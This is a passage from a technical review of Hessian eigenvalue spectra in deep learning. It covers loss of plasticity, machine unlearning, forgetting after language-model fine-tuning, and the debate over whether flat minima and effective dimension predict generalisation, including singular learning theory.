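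The spectrum of a healthy trained classifier also has a few outliers and a huge bulk near zero, but what the bulk means depends on when one measures it. After training, the weights can move along a flat direction without harming what the network has learned. Before training on new data, a near-zero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton term means that the outputs barely respond to changes along that direction, so the gradient along it is weak too. In the extreme case, a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input has zero curvature and zero gradient in all its weights, so gradient descent can't reactivate it.

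*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* also proposes L2-ER, a regulariser that targets the collapse. It preserved a broader bulk and matched or beat existing remedies on image classification and reinforcement learning. This supports a causal link between the collapse and loss of plasticity, as does the finding that several remedies designed for other reasons also prevent the collapse. *SingularClip* (2026) traces the idea to Lewandowski and colleagues, who in 2023 described loss of plasticity as a decline in the number of directions with usable curvature.

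Even if the forgetting hypothesis is right, a larger bulk of near-zero eigenvalues is not necessarily a good sign. Pushing eigenvalues toward zero might discard accidental details of the training set, but if it continues long enough, it can also remove the network's capacity to learn anything else.

### Erasing chosen examples on purpose

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. A common method takes steps that lower the loss on the examples to keep and raise it on the examples to forget. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) analyses whether such steps move the weights away from the original minimum.

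Suppose gradient descent minimises 0.7 times the loss on the examples to keep minus 0.3 times the loss on the examples to forget, with a learning rate of 0.1. Along a direction where both losses have a curvature of 10, the net curvature is 7 − 3 = 4. Each step multiplies a displacement from the minimum by 0.6, so the weights return to the minimum and unlearning is difficult. Along a direction where the loss on the examples to forget has a curvature of 10 and the other loss is flat, the net curvature is −3. Each step multiplies a displacement by 1.3, so the weights move away from the minimum.

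Chang and Khanna measure the overlap by comparing the Hessians of single examples. If a single set has N examples, each with the same curvature along one direction, their measure is N when all the examples share that direction and 1 when each has its own. This is very similar to Chatterjee and Zielinski's gradient measure. For a two-layer ReLU network on images made of a signal plus noise, Chang and Khanna prove that a weaker signal leads to more memorisation, less overlap and easier unlearning.

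This agrees with the idea that memorised examples use separate directions. But the analysis assumes that every example's gradient is zero at the minimum and that the loss is quadratic around it, and it counts escape from the minimum as success. Ordinary training also never deliberately takes steps that raise the loss on a mislabelled image.

### Language models after fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model on general text first and then fine-tune it on narrower data, which makes general ability the earlier task. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, applied the quadratic bound to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on a task testing safety or bias and a task testing ability, in both orders.

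Ung and colleagues found that models forgot safety tasks more than other tasks. A model trained on questions about social bias and then on school science questions lost 43 points of accuracy on the bias questions. In the reverse order, it lost one point on science. In a linear regression, the largest Hessian eigenvalue after the first task explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, and tasks that ended in sharper minima were forgotten more. This evidence is suggestive, since they estimated the eigenvalue from only 50 examples and studied six tasks. A higher learning rate on the second task increased forgetting, but the effect of the first task's learning rate was mixed.

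Longer pretraining can also make forgetting worse. In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported catastrophic overtraining, in which a model pretrained for longer is better before fine-tuning but worse after it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests whether flatter pretraining helps, using models with 20 to 150 million weights and up to 192 billion tokens of text. After the models were fine-tuned on computer code to the same level, pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 in those pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 in those pretrained with SAM. The advantage held when both kinds of model started from the same pretraining loss, so it did not come merely from SAM training more slowly.

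The models pretrained with SAM were also more robust to random noise added to every weight. Noise of variance s² in each weight raises the loss by about ½s² tr(H), so this result depends on the whole spectrum, not only the largest eigenvalue. We can't tell from it whether SAM lowered the outliers or the bulk, because both contribute to the trace. SAM needs two gradients per step, but using it only while the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit with little extra computation.

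That final drop in the learning rate may itself cause much of the problem. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tracked five language models through pretraining. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, a measure that also follows the trace more than the largest eigenvalue. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed level until the rate dropped, then rose steeply. In one of them, the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

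The learning rate during fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each at several rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, higher rates had damaged the models' general abilities more and changed their internal representations more. They explain this by the shape of the loss along each step. In a direction with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10, learning rates of 0.05 and 0.15 both lower the loss by 0.0375 in one step, but the second moves the weights three times as far, past the minimum and partway up the other side. A sharper starting point has the same effect as a higher rate.

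Rofin and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still works, and not decaying the learning rate until after pretraining. They point out that their evidence for the link between decay and sharpness is correlational, because they did not retrain any of the large models with a different schedule.

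## Do small eigenvalues go with better generalisation?

The last step of the forgetting hypothesis is that a network that loses the accidental details of its training set does better on new images. If so, networks with eigenvalues closer to zero should generalise better. This resembles the older flat-minimum hypothesis, which holds that minima with low curvature generalise better than sharp ones. Researchers have compared flatness with test performance in thousands of trained networks. Nearly all of them measured the largest eigenvalue, the sum of the eigenvalues, or the rise in loss after a change to the weights, and none of these measures isolates the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues.

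### Why flat minima might generalise

In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays about the same. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarises their argument, which is about description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down. In the two-weight example, if we let rounding either weight raise the loss by 0.005, a must stay within about 0.03 of its best value but b can be off by 1, so b takes about five fewer bits to store. A short description that still fits the data suggests that the model has found a regularity, because listing the examples one by one would take more bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added that a minimum must be equally flat for every weight to guarantee a short description.

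A second argument, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reviews, concerns margins. If small changes to the weights do not change how the network classifies points near its training examples, the decision boundary must lie some distance from those examples. A new image that differs slightly from a training image will then probably get the same label.

Interest in the idea grew in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues linked the poorer generalisation of networks trained with large batches to sharper minima. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small distance r of the minimum. To second order this is ½λr², where λ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues doesn't affect this measure. The comparison also can't establish cause, since batch size might affect sharpness and generalisation separately.

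### Effective dimension

Effective dimension takes the whole spectrum into account. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, define it as

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α),

where the sum runs over all eigenvalues and α is a positive constant. An eigenvalue far above α adds nearly 1 and one far below it adds nearly 0, so N is roughly the number of directions that the training data determine. With α = 0.1, the two-weight example has an effective dimension of 0.99 + 0.09 = 1.08.

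The fraction λ/(λ + α) is also the share of a fitted value that survives weight decay of strength α. With α set to the weight decay strength, the effective dimension is the sum of these shares over all directions, which makes it a natural measure for the forgetting hypothesis. It can also reflect changes in the bulk that leave sharpness the same. Suppose a network has ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.00001, and α is 0.01. The effective dimension is about 1,009, and the bulk contributes 999 of it. If training then made every bulk eigenvalue ten times smaller, the effective dimension would fall to about 110 while the sharpness stayed at 10.

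Maddox and colleagues used effective dimension to explain double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as networks get wider. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-100. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, the effective dimension and the test loss fell together as width increased, although the number of weights kept growing. They also varied both the width and the depth of a convolutional network. Among networks with near-zero training loss, wide, shallow ones had a higher effective dimension and test loss than deeper ones. Networks with the same number of weights could differ considerably in both.

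These results support a link between curvature and generalisation, but they give little evidence about the bulk. For the ResNets, Maddox and colleagues computed only 100 eigenvalues, assuming that the rest add little. In the example above, computing only 100 would have missed almost the whole sum.

One experiment tested the flattest directions in a small classifier with 2,181 weights, trained on 1,000 points from two interleaved spirals. Moving the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along the 500 flattest directions left the predicted labels unchanged across the whole plane, including at points outside the training set. Moving them only 0.1 along the three steepest directions changed the decision boundary substantially. This does not contradict the finding that deleting flat components removes memorised labels, because the spirals contained no wrong labels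 to memorise.

Later evidence is less favourable. Wang and Roberts (2023), in *SANE*, trained 225 networks on FashionMNIST with a wide range of learning rates. For the final networks, validation loss had a correlation of −0.15 with effective dimension and −0.18 with sharpness, so lower values of either measure went with slightly higher loss. When they replaced α in the effective dimension with α times the second-largest eigenvalue, its correlation with validation loss rose to 0.42.

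The rescaled effective dimension ignores the overall size of the Hessian. With α = 0.1, eigenvalues of 10, 10 and 0.1 give an effective dimension of 2.5. If the network becomes more confident and all three shrink a hundredfold, the ordinary effective dimension drops to 1.0, although the network may have forgotten nothing. The rescaled version sets α to 1% of the second-largest eigenvalue, so it stays at 2.5. The correlation of 0.42 therefore suggests that the shape of the spectrum matters more than how close the eigenvalues are to zero.

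### The gap between outliers and bulk

The ratio of the outliers to the bulk also does not depend on the overall size of the Hessian. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* proves that this ratio predicts misclassification in multinomial logistic regression, a single-layer softmax classifier.

A simpler case with squared error shows why. Suppose the inputs of two classes vary with standard deviation s in every direction around means of m and −m along one axis. The Hessian of a linear classifier is the average of xxᵀ, which has one eigenvalue of m² + s² and the rest equal to s². If m = s, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the others is 2, and the best classifier gets 16% of new examples wrong. If m = 2s, the ratio is 5 and the error is 2.3%. The size of the bulk here depends on how much members of a class differ from one another, not on any forgetting by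 the classifier.

In a deep network, training also shapes the features, and Papyan found that the class means stand out further from the bulk in deeper layers. There the ratio predicts how well a linear classifier could separate the classes using one layer's features. This is weaker than predicting test error, because a network that has memorised wrong labels can also separate its training classes well in its last layers.

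### Rescaling the weights

The best-known objection to the flat-minimum hypothesis comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the curvature. In the earlier example with loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the other two entries:

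- At a = b = 1, all four entries are 1, and the eigenvalues are 0 and 2.
- At a = 10, b = 0.1, the diagonal entries are 0.01 and 100 and the others are 1, so the eigenvalues are 0 and about 100.

Both networks multiply their input by 1, so they generalise equally well, but the second is 50 times sharper. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there is another that computes the same function and is arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the flat region makes every minimum infinitely flat, because the region of weights that compute the same function extends without end.

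In the example, the number of zero eigenvalues did not change, because each point has exactly one. Rescaling the weights by non-zero factors never changes how many eigenvalues are exactly zero, so this objection refutes the claim about sharpness but not the claim that networks with more zero eigenvalues generalise better. However, measurements can't distinguish exact zeros from very small eigenvalues, and rescaling does change the small ones. Making one layer's weights ten times smaller could raise an eigenvalue of 0.0001 to 0.01.

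Dinh and colleagues showed that sharp minima can generalise, but they did not show that SGD reaches minima with such lopsided weights. Weight decay, for example, pulls the weights from (10, 0.1) back toward (1, 1).

One way to correct for rescaling is adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight's movement relative to its size. This amounts to multiplying each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the corresponding weight. In the example, this makes every entry 1 at both points, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at both.

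A more thorough remedy is to treat all weight settings that compute the same function as a single point. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian after removing the directions of symmetry. In the example, only the product p = ab matters, so the loss is ½(p − 1)² and its curvature in p is 1 everywhere along the curve.

For squared error and networks that fit their training data exactly, Miyagawa proves that if SGD with learning rate η and batch size B is stable at a minimum, the trace of the Hessian there is at most 2B/η. Miyagawa also proves that a low trace limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, which in turn limits the error on new data if the training examples cover the data well enough. The experiment tests only the bound on the trace, which held for all 11 stable combinations of learning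 rate and batch size in a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples.

### Comparing thousands of networks

A theoretical link can still be too weak to predict which of two real networks generalises better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They varied seven settings, such as batch size, depth and weight decay, with three values each, and trained one network for every combination. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not explain differences in generalisation. They then computed 40 generalisation measures for each network.

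They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order of generalisation gap (the difference between training and test error), 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. They also computed the correlation among networks that differ in only one setting and averaged it over the seven settings.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
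|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness, not relative to weight size | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness did best, with a score of 0.48, which means it ordered about 74% of the pairs correctly. It worked well for networks that differed in learning rate (0.76) and depth (0.82) but poorly for those that differed in dropout (0.15). Jiang and colleagues measured sharpness by how far the weights could move before the training error rose above a threshold, not by Hessian eigenvalues.

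Averages of this kind can hide settings in which a measure fails completely. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same study, using 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one experimental setting.

Sharpness did worse still on larger networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, computed adaptive sharpness for four groups of networks:

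- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings had test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
- 72 image classifiers came from fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. Sharpness did not identify the best ones on ImageNet, and on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, the flatter networks did worse.
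- 50 copies of the language model BERT differed only in their random seed during fine-tuning. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.
- 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 until almost every training image was right. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter ones did better, but across all the ResNets the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure corrected for the scale of the outputs. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

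In the CIFAR-10 networks, sharpness mainly tracked the learning rate. High learning rates usually help a ResNet that starts from random weights, so flatness appears to help as well. In fine-tuning, high learning rates damage what the model learned in pretraining, so the flatter models do worse on unfamiliar images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also showed that no single definition of sharpness could work for all data. They studied a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, the average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sharpness of 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, with 1 against 0.5. Which of them generalises better depends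 on whether the true relationship involves one feature or many.

### Sensitivity to the input

Curvature might matter only because it is related to the input-output Jacobian, as MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) argue in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*. This Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and if it is large, small changes to an image can alter the prediction a lot. The Gauss-Newton term contains products of the Jacobians of every layer after the first, so a larger input-output Jacobian tends to raise the outlier eigenvalues. A network that computes abx has Jacobian ab, which is 1 at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the rescaling that changes sharpness does not affect it.

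MacDonald and colleagues prove that a network that fits its training data generalises well if its Jacobian is small at the training examples and there are enough of them. They tested this by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of weight decay. Without weight decay, the training loss and the sharpness both ended near zero, but the Jacobian and the generalisation gap were relatively large. With weight decay, the minima were sharper and the gap was smaller.

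Confidence explains why the flattest networks did worse. Without weight decay, the weights of a network trained with cross-entropy keep growing, and the rising confidence shrinks the Hessian. Weight decay prevents this and also limits the Jacobian. Eigenvalues can therefore approach zero while generalisation gets worse, without any forgetting. Confidence may also explain part of the larger gap, since MacDonald and colleagues measured the gap using the loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

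MacDonald and colleagues also tried label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels), mixup, data augmentation and SAM. All four reduced the Jacobian at moderate strength, but only SAM reduced sharpness. In one case, a ResNet-18 trained at the highest learning rate, larger batches lowered the Jacobian but widened the generalisation gap. This is consistent with the theorem, because the Jacobian at the training images can miss large changes in the network's output between them. They call the link between the Jacobian and sharpness an assumption rather than a theorem, and did not calculate their bound for any network.

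### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved away from the claim that flatter minima generalise better. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation. In small synthetic tasks, a tighter decision boundary raised sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly, so high curvature need not indicate memorisation.

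*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which flat minima generalise poorly and sharp ones generalise perfectly, and proves that SAM can generalise poorly on smooth convex problems that a model can fit exactly. These constructions rule out a general theorem that flatter minima generalise better, but they don't show what happens in typical image classifiers. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, reports some support for a preference for flat minima, because SGD usually ends in flatter regions than full-batch training at the same learning rate. But it calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation subtle.

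The most systematic recent test had a more positive result, but not for Hessian eigenvalues alone. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each measure of sharpness with a measure of complexity. They trained groups of networks with different settings and kept those with a low training loss. Among pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, they counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

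They compared the trace of the Hessian, adjusted for the size of each weight, with a finite-scale version of it. The finite-scale version is the average rise in loss after adding random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The table gives the error rates. "Weight norm" is the length of the weight vector, and "output norm" is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images.

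| Network | Trace, weight norm | Finite-scale, weight norm | Trace, output norm | Finite-scale, output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 | 13.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
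| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |

When paired with the weight norm, the trace was about as good as guessing for four of the six groups, but the finite-scale version worked for three of those four. The choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue usually mattered much less than the size of the change to the weights. The output norm was more reliable than the weight norm, especially when Cheng and colleagues pooled different architectures. This may be because the output norm partly measures confidence, which shrinks the Hessian without improving generalisation. No pair of measures worked well for the WideResNet without batch normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether it needs better measures or a third factor.

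The finite-scale measure combines the effects of the outliers and the bulk, as did the earlier tests that added random noise to language models' weights. Its success suggests that the loss some distance from the minimum is more informative about generalisation than the curvature at the minimum.

### What second derivatives miss

Two valleys can differ in width even if the Hessian is zero at the bottom of both. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ have second derivatives 12w² and 30w⁴, which are both zero at the minimum. But w⁴ stays below 0.0001 only for w between −0.1 and 0.1, while w⁶ does so between about −0.22 and 0.22. Sharpness, trace and effective dimension are zero for both, so they don't capture this difference.

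Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures such valleys by how quickly they narrow. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^c as ε falls, where c is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w², lowering ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the valley 100 times narrower, so c is ½. If it is w⁴, the valley becomes only 10 times narrower, so c is ¼. A commenter on the blog post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the general rule that w^(2k) has a coefficient of 1/(2k). With d weights and positive curvature in every direction, c is d/2. A direction along which the loss does not change adds nothing to c.

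Rescaling the weights multiplies the volume by a constant but leaves the exponent unchanged. For ½(ab − 1)², the coefficient is therefore ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though the sharpness differs by a factor of about 50.

The theory makes predictions about Bayesian learners, which weigh all possible weights by how well they explain the data. With n training examples and an average training loss of L, such a learner prefers regions of weight space where

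nL + c ln n

is low. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.010 and a coefficient of 100, and another has a loss of 0.005 and a coefficient of 120. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 1,021 and 1,155, so the learner prefers the simpler region. With a million examples they are about 11,400 and 6,700, and it prefers the region with the lower loss. When the model can represent the true relationship, the theory also predicts that the average loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about c/n, so a lower coefficient means better generalisation.

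This gives a precise version of the idea that details needed by few examples are not worth keeping. Suppose that fitting one mislabelled image lowers its loss by 5 but needs one more direction with positive curvature, which adds ½ to c. With 50,000 training images, the penalty rises by ½ ln 50,000, or about 5.4, so a Bayesian learner would leave the image misclassified. If two such images could share the direction, fitting both would lower the loss by 10 and be worthwhile.

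But SGD is not a Bayesian learner, and networks trained with it often memorise thousands of wrong labels. The commenter argues that Bayesian quantities still matter for real training, but the calculation describes what a Bayesian learner would prefer and doesn't show what SGD forgets.

To estimate the coefficient in a trained network, Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed in 2023 to sample weights near the trained ones by taking noisy gradient steps, with a weak pull back toward the starting point. If L̄ is the average loss of the samples and L the loss at the trained weights, the estimate is

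c ≈ n(L̄ − L) / ln n.

They checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the correct values are known from theory. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the pull has strength γ, the estimate equals half the effective dimension computed with α = γ ln n / n. The two measures differ only where the loss is not quadratic. For the loss w⁴, the effective dimension at the minimum is zero, but the estimate is close to ¼ if the pull is weak enough.
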